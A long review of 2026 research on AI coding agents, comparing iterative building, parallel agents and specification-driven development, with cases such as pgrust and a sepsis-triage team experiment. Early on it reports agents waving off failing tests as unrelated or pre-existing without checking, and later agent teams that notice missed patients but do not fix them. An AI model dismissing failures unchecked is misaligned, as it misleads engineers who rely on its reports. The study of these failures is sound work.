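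The agents' own tests were very weak evidence that their code worked. Of the stages that ended with the agent's tests passing, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. When a final test failed, agents dismissed the failure as unrelated to their change or older than it in 321 of 367 cases, but they had run the same test on the earlier code to check in only 23 of those 321.

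Better written requirements wouldn't have prevented most of these failures. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The requirements stated outright the behaviour that the agent got wrong in 34 cases and implied it in another 12. In the remaining 14, it followed from the original code. The agent had the information but misread or overlooked it, and its own tests didn't catch the mistake.

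FeatureArc doesn't compare building first with designing first, because every agent received written requirements for the current stage and none for later ones. The agents also lacked feedback that a team would normally have. In 236 of the 1,304 stages that failed the tests of new behaviour, the hidden tests did not compile against the agent's code, often because a required name was missing. A colleague who tried to use that code would have noticed the problem immediately.

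### When someone reports the faults

Feng and colleagues tested how agents perform when a user does report faults. They gave 12 models the same 61 tasks in three versions, with identical final requirements and checks. In the first, the agent received all the requirements at the start. In the second, a simulated user supplied them gradually. In the third, the user also reported failures, and the agent had up to two chances to correct each stage. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed for all 12 models combined and for four of them.

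| Model | All requirements at the start | Gradual requests | Gradual requests and failure reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |

These results show that agents work better in small steps with outside checks, but not that planning the steps is unnecessary. Agents did worst when handed the complete requirements, but a list of requirements isn't a design, because it states what the software must do and leaves open how to build it. The gradual versions also gave agents extra help. Somebody had already put the requests in a sensible order, and the simulated user left out anything that already worked, so each new request told the agent what was still missing.

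Agents often failed to fix a fault after it was reported to them. Only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct within the two attempts. When an agent did fix the reported fault, another requirement was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. Agents also damaged finished work, and 11.4% of requirements that had passed failed at a later check. FeatureArc found that agents broke existing behaviour less often, in 3.3% of runs, but it counted only runs in which the new feature worked.

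An agent that is good at fixing faults when corrected may still break what already works. DeepSeek V4 Flash and its successor, V4.1 Flash, both completed 70.5% of tasks, but V4 Flash repaired about twice the share of failed stages and broke more of what already worked. Grok 4.6 had the best repair rate of all 12 models but was the worst at preserving what worked. An engineer using such an agent can end up reporting new faults as it fixes old ones.

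The unsuccessful runs also show the oracle problem. In 75.3% of them, the agent never tried the feature as a user would, or tested an internal part or a stand-in instead. In one example, a routine for merging data passed the agent's test while the live service kept its old behaviour. On tasks that no model completed, the main cause of 32.4% of failures was that different components held inconsistent versions of the same information, compared with 2.6% on tasks that at least one model solved. A local repair can leave such an inconsistency in place. Deciding which component owns each piece of information is ordinary design work, and probably where thinking ahead would help most.

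### Code that passes and is still hard to change

Passing tests is also weak evidence that code will be easy to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 problems divided into 196 steps. At each step, an agent extended its own program to meet new requirements, without knowing what would come next. In one problem, the agent builds a code-search tool for Python and later has to add other programming languages. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every function has to rewrite much of the tool, which it could have avoided by keeping those rules in a separate component.

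The researchers measured erosion, their term for how much of each program's complexity is concentrated in a few large functions. They score each function by multiplying the number of independent paths through it by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total score that comes from functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines scores 200. Ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each score 20 apiece, or 200 in total, so a program made of all eleven functions has an erosion of 50%.

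Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-written Python repositories. It averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in the human code. In one run, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 because the agent kept adding near-identical branches for each new option. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents started each program from scratch while the human histories came from existing repositories, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. But the agents clearly tended to add to existing code.

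No agent passed every step of any problem, and the best one passed all the tests at 14.8% of steps. Snorkel AI lists similar rates for more recent models, with 16.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 14.3% for Opus 5.5. The measure is strict because one early fault can count against every later step. These results also don't prove that eroded code caused the failures. In FeatureArc, pass rates stayed steady after successful stages, which suggests that undetected errors matter more than untidy code over a handful of extensions.

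Orlanski and colleagues also told three OpenAI models to write a plan before coding. Their programs started cleaner but deteriorated at about the same rate. The share of steps that passed every test fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, although the models did slightly better on the main requirements. This is weak evidence against designing first, since the agents wrote the plans themselves, nobody reviewed them, and the plans could not allow for later requirements. But it suggests that simply asking an agent for a plan achieves little.

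Maintainers, who decide what enters a project, apply standards that automated tests don't cover. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four of them to review 296 agent-written changes to three open-source projects, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. That figure allows for inconsistency among the reviewers, who approved only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had accepted. Some rejected changes were poorly written, and others broke other code or failed to fix the original problem. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well out of date, and each agent had one attempt with no chance to respond to comments. METR doesn't regard the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

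Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a newer test of the same question. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built the test with more than 20 maintainers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a change scores zero if it fails any requirement that a maintainer would insist on before merging. In October 2026, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 out of 100 on the test's main set of hard tasks, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The score includes partial credit for quality, so it isn't the share of changes a maintainer would merge.

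### When iteration is enough

Iteration works well when a good oracle exists and the team can easily undo a mistake. Shafique and colleagues asked an agent to replace the text-matching library in one of their utilities, ptx, with a faster one. The agent finished in about 15 minutes. It also noticed that the new library didn't support a style of pattern that two options required, and asked a person what to do. A long design document would have added little to a change like this. Even a large project can have a strong oracle. An engineer rewriting a database such as PostgreSQL in another language can run the old and new versions on the same queries and compare the answers.

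Public interfaces are much harder to undo. Suppose the shop lets its partners cancel an item by its position in the order, such as item 3, and every test passes. If the shop deletes cancelled items, cancelling item 2 turns item 3 into item 2, and a partner who next cancels item 3 will cancel the wrong product. An agent could switch to permanent item numbers in minutes before release, but after release every partner has to change its own program, and the shop has to support both methods until the last partner has switched.

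Decisions about stored data can be even harder to undo. If the shop deletes cancelled items for six months and its accountants then ask for a record of them, restoring the old code won't bring the records back. No test would have failed in the meantime, because nobody had yet said the history mattered.

A throwaway version can still help with both decisions if the shop builds it before any partner or real order depends on it. Partners could try the interface, and accountants could look at sample records. The shop would still have to settle the interface and the data format before release. Suppose it has 40 partners, and each would spend three hours adapting to a changed interface, for a total of 120 hours. Two engineers spend a day discussing the interface, which takes 16 hours of their combined time. If the discussion cuts the chance of such a change from 30% to 10%, it saves the partners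 24 hours on average. The same discussion would be a waste of time for a change that an agent could reverse in 15 minutes.

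## What does building in parallel add, and what does it break?

Once an attempt at a feature costs only a few dollars, a team can afford to run several agents at once. The phrase "parallel agents" can mean two very different practices. In competing attempts, several agents each build the same feature, and somebody compares the results and keeps one. In divided work, each agent builds a different part, and somebody has to combine the parts. Competing attempts can help a team find what a change affects, but divided work often makes that harder because the agents are all changing the same program at once.

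### What competing attempts reveal

Suppose the online shop gives three agents the same request for single-item cancellation. One deletes the item, one marks it as cancelled, and one adds a line with a negative price. All three versions may pass their tests, but anyone who compares them can see that the request didn't specify how to record a cancellation. If only one agent had made an attempt, it would have chosen a method, and perhaps nobody would have noticed that there was a choice.

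The attempts can also change different parts of the code. If one agent edits the CSV export and two don't, an engineer can see this by comparing the lists of changed files, and then ask whether the export needs to change. The comparison takes minutes, even if reading all three versions would take a day.

Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of finding the export. With one attempt, the shop misses it 40% of the time without warning. With three independent attempts, all three find it 22% of the time, all three miss it 6% of the time, and in the remaining 72% they disagree, which exposes the problem. But if the agents always succeed or fail together, all three still miss it 40% of the time, and comparing their results doesn't expose the miss.

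Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) found that two runs of the same model on the same program differed by about 7 percentage points, on average, in the share of hidden tests they passed. But agents that run the same model on the same request can also miss things for many of the same reasons. If neither the request nor the cancellation code mentions the export, three matching lists may only mean that all three agents stopped searching at the same point. Using different models, or asking one agent to start from the database, would probably make the agents less likely to miss the same things.

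### Five designs for one feature

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Multi-Design Generation for Repository-Level Feature Addition*, automated both the competing attempts and the choice between them. Their system, RAIM, first builds a graph of how the repository's packages, files, classes and functions contain, import, extend or call one another. A language model picks files that look relevant, and RAIM follows the links from them over several rounds to find related functions. RAIM then gives the model those functions' callers and dependencies, and the model writes five designs, each listing the places to modify or create and the logic to put there. The model turns each design into a patch, or set of edits.

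RAIM then analyses the impact of each patch, using the graph to count the code that calls the changed parts and the code those parts rely on. It also runs the related existing tests that passed before the patch and writes new tests for the feature. The model uses these results to score every patch on five criteria, such as safety for existing callers, and selects one.

In one example, the task was to add an option to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of its classes. The option would control whether classes from Python's standard library appear in the diagrams. An earlier system called Agentless discarded those classes while reading the source code. This did what the request literally asked, but any user-written class that extended a standard-library class lost its inheritance link in the diagram. RAIM chose a design that kept the classes in memory, hid them only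 when drawing, and changed the start-up file to accept the new option. In another Pylint task, Agentless wrote a new output format but never registered it with the code that loads formats. RAIM avoided this ordinary integration gap by choosing a design that changed the loader.

Liu and colleagues tested RAIM on 114 tasks that required writing code to match updated documentation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, RAIM completed 45 tasks and Agentless completed 14. On the 53 tasks that required edits to several files, RAIM completed 10 and Agentless completed 2. These models are old, so comparisons between versions of RAIM are more informative than the totals.

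With DeepSeek-V3.2, the full system completed 39 tasks. When it generated a single patch directly, it completed 24. When it generated five designs but chose among them without the impact analysis, it completed only 26. Extra designs were therefore worth little until the system had a good way to judge them. Adding still more designs didn't help either:

| Designs per task | Tasks where at least one design worked | Tasks where RAIM selected a working one |
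|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42 | 36 |
| 5 | 44 | 39 |
| 7 | 48 | 37 |
| 9 | 46 | 33 |

The middle column also shows how strongly failures overlap. A single patch succeeded on 21% of tasks. At that rate, five independent attempts would have produced at least one working patch on about 79 of the 114 tasks, but the actual five did so on only 44. Even with Gemini, all five designs failed on 60 tasks. Some tasks are harder than others, so the overlap doesn't prove that the designs missed the same places, but it does mean that five attempts give much less protection than five independent ones would.

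RAIM also discards the four losing patches, along with any disagreement among them. Liu and colleagues measured how well a model chooses among designs, but they didn't test whether an engineer who compared all five would notice an undecided question or a missing file.

### Two correct branches, one broken program

Agents working in parallel usually each edit a separate branch in a separate worktree. When someone merges two branches, git compares each with their most recent common ancestor. If both branches changed the same lines in different ways, git stops and reports a textual conflict. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) describes a replay of 5,936 merges between pull requests that had changed some of the same source files. Of these merges, 1,252 (21%) produced textual conflicts.

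Comparing lists of changed files is a poor substitute for trying the merge. In a separate sample of 167 conflicts, 79 involved pull requests with no changed file in common. A branch can contain other people's recent work that doesn't appear in its own diff, and git includes that work in the merge. A trial merge took a median of 0.02 seconds, and Subramanian and colleagues recommend checking every pair when the check is this fast.

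A merge without textual conflicts can still produce a broken program. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes build conflicts, where the merged code doesn't compile or fails automatic checks of the source, from semantic conflicts, where it compiles but the two changes contradict each other. *RefFilter* (2025) describes semantic conflicts as changes that are correct on their own but cause unintended behaviour when combined. Git can't report these because it compares text and never runs the program.

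*Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) gives a simple example. A program cleans up text by calling a function that removes extra spaces. Earlier edits left it calling the function twice, although once would be enough. Two developers notice this on separate branches, and each deletes a different call.

| Version | Calls that remain | Test for extra spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | Passes |
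| First developer's branch | 1 | Passes |
| Second developer's branch | 1 | Passes |
| Merged program | 0 | Fails |

Each developer made a correct change and could have tested it, but Git applies both deletions, and the merged program no longer removes extra spaces. Rerunning the tests after the merge will catch this fault if one of them checks for extra spaces.

Rerunning every test after a merge sometimes misses a conflict between features. Suppose one agent adds single-item cancellation to the shop by marking items as cancelled, while another adds a job that awards loyalty points for every item in an order. Each agent works on a branch without the other's feature, so neither set of tests checks whether cancelled items earn points. After the merge, every test passes, but customers earn points for items they cancelled. To prevent this, somebody has to consider the two features together.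 They could decide beforehand that any program reading an order must skip cancelled items, or write a test afterwards that combines both features.

### Agents that share a codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two agents can add different features to the same library. In each of 652 tasks, the two features were compatible, but the agents usually had to change overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies of the code and could message each other. The researchers then merged the two copies, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and ran the tests for both features.

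When two GPT-5 agents each built one of two features, they succeeded on 28% of the tasks, while one GPT-5 agent that built both succeeded on 48%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26% and 47%. Messages between the agents made textual conflicts less common but didn't raise the success rate. The agents mostly discussed where they would edit, and often failed to agree on what the code should do.

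In one task, two agents exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words in total, about adding two options to the same function. They agreed in detail on line numbers. One option should have been off by default, but an agent reported it as on, and neither noticed the mistake. In another task, one agent had to rotate photographs according to the camera's orientation data, and the other had to crop them afterwards. They agreed on the order and both expected a clean merge. There were no merge conflicts, but the resulting code cropped the photographs without rotating them.

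In a small trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds another feature that has to work, success would fall somewhat even if coordination got no harder. A 68.6% chance that two features both work implies about 83% for each, assuming they succeed or fail independently. At that rate, three features would all work about 57% of the time and four about 47%. The observed rates were lower, so coordination probably got harder too.

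CooperBench is a severe test, and its models are well out of date. Its agents also never saw the merged program, so they couldn't repair it. Lyu and colleagues tested newer models in a more favourable arrangement, where a main agent divides a new program among subagents working in one shared directory, then combines and tests their work. On 30 randomly chosen programs, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 84.2% of the hidden tests with subagents and 79.5% alone, but one program accounted for more than half of that difference. Using subagents raised the average cost per program from $5.50 to $14.30 and reduced the average time only from 61 minutes to 52.

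Across three models and two sets of tasks, subagents raised scores by about 1 to 5 percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better. Subagents helped more on hard programs, partly because they checked more of the work. The agents could run an existing version of each of these programs for comparison. On 16 hard programs, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points and nearly quadrupled the cost. A single agent gained 6.7 points for 50% more money when the researchers added a short instruction to try out the existing version thoroughly before writing any code.

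So dividing the work doesn't have to lower quality when one agent is responsible for combining the parts, but it does little to improve quality. These agents were building new programs. Changes to an existing program may be harder to divide, because more of the work involves code that several features already use.

Other researchers have agents announce their plans before they edit. In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents claim files and broadcast their intended changes. Its main experiment produced no semantic conflicts, compared with a reported 5–10% for an earlier system in which agents edited the same text simultaneously. *Claim Plane* (2026) notes that separate worktrees keep agents' edits apart but don't show that their planned changes are compatible. It has each agent declare its planned changes so that a control program can detect incompatible plans before any agent writes the risky code. These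 declarations serve part of the purpose of a design document, and an agent can write one in seconds.

### pgrust: the same database, rebuilt twice

PostgreSQL has been in development for nearly 40 years and contains about a million lines of C. In April 2026 Michael Malis, who had run a very large PostgreSQL installation, began rebuilding it from scratch in Rust. In his blog post *pgrust*, he reports that he and Codex had simple queries running in a little over three hours. After two weeks he had 250,000 lines of code, which passed a third of PostgreSQL's regression tests, a collection of roughly 50,000 queries with known correct results.

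Malis started using several agents in the second week, because the remaining features seemed independent. He assigned one agent to date functions, one to views and one to storing very large values. They wrote tens of thousands of lines in two to three hours, and then he spent another two hours merging them. All the features required changes to the same parser, planner and executor, the components that read a query, choose how to run it, and run it. The next day he told the agents to work in small pieces and merge each one as soon as it passed its tests. That kept the branches from diverging much, and he increased the number of agents to 17 before his computer ran out of processing power.

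He also found that a feature's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. Codex took longer to add support for comments on tables than to add most of the support for JSON, a common data format, though table comments were a much smaller feature. Table comments required changes to existing code, while the JSON support was mostly new code.

In a later post, *pgrust update at 67 postgres compatibility and accelerating*, Malis reports running eight Codex accounts, merging 280 pull requests in two weeks, and passing two-thirds of the queries. In *Postgres in Rust*, he describes opening up to 20 sessions at once, usually one for each test file that still failed. *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?*, an independent analysis of the project, says this version reached 96% in early May. Malis still replaced it, and pgrust's README now lists it as an older implementation, in an archive dated 23 June.

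For the second attempt, Malis used c2rust to mechanically translate PostgreSQL's C code into Rust. The result relied heavily on code that Rust's safety checks don't cover, but it could already run the regression tests. He split it into about a thousand packages, which Claude rewrote and audited one at a time. This took 13 days and produced 2.4 million lines. The new version matched PostgreSQL's expected output on all 46,066 regression queries. According to *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests*, it also passes the isolation tests, which check how simultaneous transactions affect one another, and can start from an existing PostgreSQL 18.3 data directory.

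This is strong evidence that pgrust answers those queries as PostgreSQL does. The independent analysis compared 18 of the test files with the originals and found them identical, so there is no sign that anyone made the tests easier. But the analysis also identifies several things that the regression result doesn't establish:

- **Simultaneous use.** The public test script runs about 230 test programs one after another, while PostgreSQL's own runner uses around twenty sessions at once. The isolation tests cover some of this behaviour, but the script doesn't run them by default.
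- **Survival of data after a crash.** The script turns off fsync, the operation that forces data onto the disk. This is normal for regression tests, but it means they can't show whether saved data survives a power cut. The first version of pgrust had a related fault, in which some changes never reached the disk.
- **Compatibility with add-ons.** Many PostgreSQL users depend on extensions written in C, and existing extensions don't work with pgrust.

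Malis says pgrust is not yet ready for production. It is also weak evidence that parallel agents can do without a design. In the first attempt, agents had to work out the shared components as they went, and their changes collided. The second attempt succeeded, but it started from a design that PostgreSQL's developers had worked out over decades. They had already decided how to divide the program and how its parts should communicate, so an agent could rewrite one package inside a working system. Malis also switched from Codex to Claude between attempts, so the existing design may not fully explain the second one's success.

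### Who checks the whole program?

When several agents divide a program, each can finish its own part while none examines the combined result. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested how this affects safety. In their main experiment, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

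The experiment compared a single agent doing the whole task with a team in which a manager agent divided the task among eight coder agents running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's safety is therefore hard to predict from how one agent performs, or even from how the same team performs on another task.

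The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the term for people in a group failing to act on a problem that any of them would have dealt with alone. They used another model to label the agents' logs and found that teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to attempt a fix when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

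They then tried several ways to improve the teams. The table shows the average gain on the sepsis task and how much of that gain the same three behaviours explain.

| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team, in points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
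| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished system and could change any file. Group chat helped somewhat with two of the models but wasn't reliable overall. Agents could use it to report problems, but no agent had the job of looking for them or the authority to fix them everywhere. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the whole system didn't close the gap either, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the whole system's safety.

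The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing the task and gave to every coder, worked differently. It didn't make the agents test the complete program more often, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it led them to make more cautious decisions within their own parts. That would explain why the combination worked best, since the specification influenced each part as an agent built it and the lead checked how the parts behaved together.

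All the agents were Claude models, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on the news recommender. The experiment also measured a choice between safety and cost, not missed code paths. But the same behaviour could easily leave integration gaps. An agent the shop has told to build only the cancel button might notice that the CSV export is now wrong and leave it alone because it isn't part of the task.

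## Do written specifications find gaps that iteration misses?

A team can use a written specification to assign the CSV export to an agent before work starts, but only if somebody knows the change affects the export. Experienced developers can miss most of what a change will affect when they try to predict it, and an agent drafting a specification searches the code in much the same way as an agent editing it. Specifications are more useful for settling questions that wouldn't come up in a test run, such as how a program should handle a nonsensical request. They can also help a team find affected code, provided someone repeatedly checks them against the codebase, which is itself a form of iteration.

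### Three tools and three meanings

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, compared three tools for specification-driven development in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025). She found that people used the term for three different practices:

- **Spec-first.** The team writes a specification for the task at hand and may discard it once the feature is finished.
- **Spec-anchored.** The team keeps the specification and edits it whenever the feature changes.
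- **Spec-as-source.** People edit only the specification, and agents generate all the code from it.

Böckeler considered Amazon's Kiro the simplest of the three tools. It guides the user through a requirements document, a design and a list of tasks. Each requirement has acceptance criteria, conditions the finished feature must meet. For the online shop, one might be "Given an order with three items, when the customer cancels one, then the total falls by that item's price."

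GitHub's Spec Kit starts with a "constitution" of project-wide rules, followed by a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. The agent drafts the specification from a short description, and the developer reviews it. The startup Tessl treats specifications rather than code as the main product, so its approach is closest to spec-as-source.

*The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), which proposes a rival method, classifies both Kiro and Spec Kit as spec-first. Kiro's specifications are deleted after the feature ships. Spec Kit is meant to keep them, but in practice it creates a new branch for each change and leaves the old text behind. This classification relies heavily on Böckeler's observations from September 2025, and the tools change quickly. If it still holds, a specification can help with the feature it describes but probably won't help an engineer catch problems when changing that feature a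 year later.

### The waterfall objection

Critics compare tools such as Kiro and Spec Kit to the waterfall model, in which teams completed extensive documentation before writing code. Zaninotto argues in *Spec-Driven Development* that such planning fails because it piles up untested assumptions. In one of his examples, a developer wanted a time-tracking application to display the current date, and Spec Kit produced eight files with 1,300 lines of text. Both tools also put code in their technical specifications, so developers have to review it there and again in the finished program.

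Zaninotto also writes that agents drafting specifications explore a codebase through text search and file navigation, and "often miss existing functions that need updates". The resulting specification can look thorough but omit the same integration points that a coding agent would have overlooked.

He prefers to build small features one at a time and correct the agent as he goes. He used this method to make a 3D sculpting tool in about ten hours, without a specification. That was a new program, so it is weak evidence about how to change a large existing one. Anthropic reports a similar shift in its security reviews, where detailed architecture review has become "a less critical gate" because teams can build several prototypes in hours.

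Defenders reply that a specification no longer has to be slow to write or hard to change. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) points out that a developer can draft one in minutes, in conversation with the agent that will implement it. A writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends that, before any coding begins, a second agent search the draft for contradictions, missing failure cases, and ways to meet the written criteria while defeating their purpose.

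The same writer wants the document to shrink as the code develops. Once the interfaces and tests exist, the team should delete text that repeats them and keep what code expresses badly, such as business reasons, non-goals and important invariants. Otherwise, an agent may try to follow both the code and an outdated description of it. In Anthropic's playbook, agents also add lessons to the documents by diagnosing problems in live software and writing them up as a new statement of intent.

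This reply answers the objection about timing, but it doesn't make the first draft more complete. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, tried to fix that by making the agents consult the repository at every stage, from specification to implementation, and checking each document against it. Across 128 runs on 32 features in five repositories, an AI judge's average quality score rose by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. The gain was statistically significant but small, and the score doesn't measure how many affected places the agents missed.

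### How much developers foresee

The best evidence on how well people predict a change's impact comes from a 1990s study at the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson. Lindvall and Sandahl followed one project for four years and studied two of its releases (*How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change*, 1998). As part of normal planning, the developers listed the classes they expected to change for each new requirement. (A class is a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it.) The researchers compared the lists with the classes that actually changed.

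According to *Impact Analysis*, a later book chapter by Jönsson and Lindvall, the system had 136 classes, and the developers predicted that 30 would change. All 30 did, but so did 64 others. The predictions had 100% precision and about 32% recall (30/94). For individual requirements, up to seven times as many classes changed as predicted. The developers were also unaware of their strengths and weaknesses at predicting changes, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had listed every class that would change.

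*Leveraging Historical Associations between Requirements and Source Code to Identify Impacted Classes* (2018) gives very different figures for the same project, with an average recall of 76% and a precision of 96%. The difference may come from averaging the results in another way or using the other release. The chapter's figures are easier to trust because Lindvall ran the original study and the chapter includes the full counts.

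The developers changed the other 64 classes during implementation, so the low recall doesn't mean that they released an incomplete product. In this project, they found about two-thirds of the classes they needed to change while building the release. They were also free to depart from their plans, so some of the extra changes may reflect a different design. They made their predictions to estimate costs and choose requirements, and neither task needed an exhaustive list.

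They rarely relied on design documents to make these predictions. Most often they asked a knowledgeable colleague, and after that they read the source code. About half also consulted the project's design models, but developers considered them too coarse and didn't trust them to be up to date.

There seems to be no true replication of the Ericsson study. Lindvall's *Impact analysis in software evolution* (2003) returned to the same project. In *Do Programmers do Change Impact Analysis?*, Jiang, McMillan and Santelices filmed nine professional programmers repairing two bugs, but they were studying whether and how programmers analyse impact at all. The Ericsson figure also can't show whether people or agents are better at predicting what a change will affect. Fattha and colleagues' agents had higher recall on the Ansible issues, but they predicted files for one issue at a time, while the Ericsson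 developers predicted classes for a whole release.

### A specification checked 14 times

An author can improve an incomplete specification by comparing it with the code and adding what is missing. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, used this approach much more extensively than most teams would. He had an agent change a 717,725-line VS Code extension that lets users send requests to an AI model from a panel.

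Much of the program assumed that the panel would stay open until the model had finished its answer. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close the panel and reopen it later, without losing or duplicating any of the answer. This meant removing an invariant on which the surrounding code depended. His request described the desired behaviour but not which parts of the program had to change. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, worked in five phases:

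| Phase | What the agent did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ideate | Studied the request and the existing code | An agreed scope |
| Specify | Wrote a specification | 110 files to change |
| Refine | Checked the specification against the code in 14 passes | About 85 corrections and 160 files to change |
| Code | Implemented the specification in three steps | A first version after about 2 hours 22 minutes |
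| Verify | Checked the code against the specification in 17 passes | 116 corrections |

Every pass used a fresh session. Abenhaïm skimmed the specification and didn't review the generated code. The whole operation took three days and cost $2,430 in model use.

The refinement passes found affected places that the first draft had missed. The list grew from 110 files to 122 in two passes, then stayed at 122 for the next three. Anyone who stopped there would have missed the 38 files that later passes added, 16 of them in the ninth pass.

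Even so, after 14 passes of reading, the finished specification did not list at least 29 of the 189 files that the agent ended up changing. If every listed file did change, the first draft named 58% of the final set and the finished specification named 85%. Some of the extra files may reflect choices made during coding rather than oversights.

Abenhaïm describes the task as having no test oracle. No existing test covered the new behaviour, but the agent wrote unit tests as it worked, and a separate session fixed the errors they exposed. The project's older tests showed no regressions. Nobody ran the program itself until all 17 verification passes were complete. It then worked as specified the first time, and Abenhaïm observed no bugs in about thirty further sessions.

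Abenhaïm set no stopping rule in advance and continued verification until two consecutive passes found nothing. The number of corrections per pass didn't fall steadily. The fourth pass made 21, the fifth made 2 and the eighth made 13. Three passes in a row then made 4 each before the fifteenth made 10.

Two clean passes prove only that the agent compared the code with the specification twice and reported no differences. If one fault remained and each pass had an independent 50% chance of finding it, both would still miss it 25% of the time. With a 10% chance per pass, both would miss it 81% of the time. If the model couldn't recognise that kind of fault at all, every pass would report no differences, however many Abenhaïm ran.

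These passes also can't reveal a requirement that the specification omits, because they treat the specification as correct. Repeated audits didn't find the features missing from Shafique and colleagues' version of make for a similar reason.

The thirty sessions of use are a valuable independent check, but they could easily miss a rare fault. A fault that appeared in one session out of fifty would have about a 55% chance of not appearing in any of the thirty. Race conditions are often rare, and the risk of them was one of the main difficulties in this task. In a race condition, the result depends on the exact timing of events, such as a user closing the panel just as new text arrives.

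Abenhaïm's company makes the agent, and he wrote the program, ran the experiment and judged the result. He has published the specification and more than 1,500 pages of logs, but the source code is private, so nobody else can repeat the experiment. He also didn't try another method. A build-first agent with the same $2,430 might have found the missing files sooner, as parts of the program broke. The case does show that an agent can successfully make a very large change using a repeatedly checked specification instead of tests for the new behaviour.

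### What code can't decide

A change can modify every necessary file and still be wrong because nobody decided what the program should do in an unusual case. UT Austin's teaching slides *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity* illustrate this with a rate limiter, which stops clients from making too many requests.

Each client has a balance of tokens. Every request uses some tokens, and the balance refills over time up to a fixed capacity. If the client has too few tokens for a request, the limiter refuses it and returns a time to try again. The written description covered these rules and the input and output types, but it didn't specify how many tokens a request could validly use. Six agents each built the limiter from this description: two running Claude Haiku, two Claude Sonnet, one Claude Opus and one GPT-5.5. All six versions then processed the same 22 events.

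| Request | What the six versions did | What the slides' authors wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 0 | All six accepted it | Reject it as invalid |
| Cost of −1 | Five accepted it, and four let the balance exceed capacity | Reject it as invalid |
| Cost of 10, with a capacity of 5 | Five returned a finite time to retry | Refuse it and tell the client never to retry |

The errors follow from the ordinary formula. If a client has a full balance of 5 and makes a request that costs −1, the limiter sets the balance to 5 − (−1) = 6. For the request that costs 10, the limiter calculates that the client is 5 tokens short and, at one token per second, returns a wait time of five seconds. But the balance can never rise above 5, so every retry will fail.

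An engineer can learn from the code that it accepts a negative cost, but not whether that is a mistake or a deliberate way to give tokens back. Someone has to decide, preferably before other programs depend on the behavior. Comparing several attempts helps only when they differ, and here all six agents accepted a cost of zero. The single-item cancellation feature requires a similar decision. If a customer cancels the only item in an order, the shop could cancel the whole order, keep an empty one or refuse the request.

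The slides recommend having an agent read the interface, its callers and its tests, then list every unusual case without deciding how to handle it. A person makes those decisions and records them as numbered rules. The agent then writes a test for each rule and checks whether the rest of the program follows it. In the slides' example, this last check finds a batch program that expects every refusal to come with a finite waiting time. The agent can recognise this integration gap because someone has written down that some requests should never be retried.

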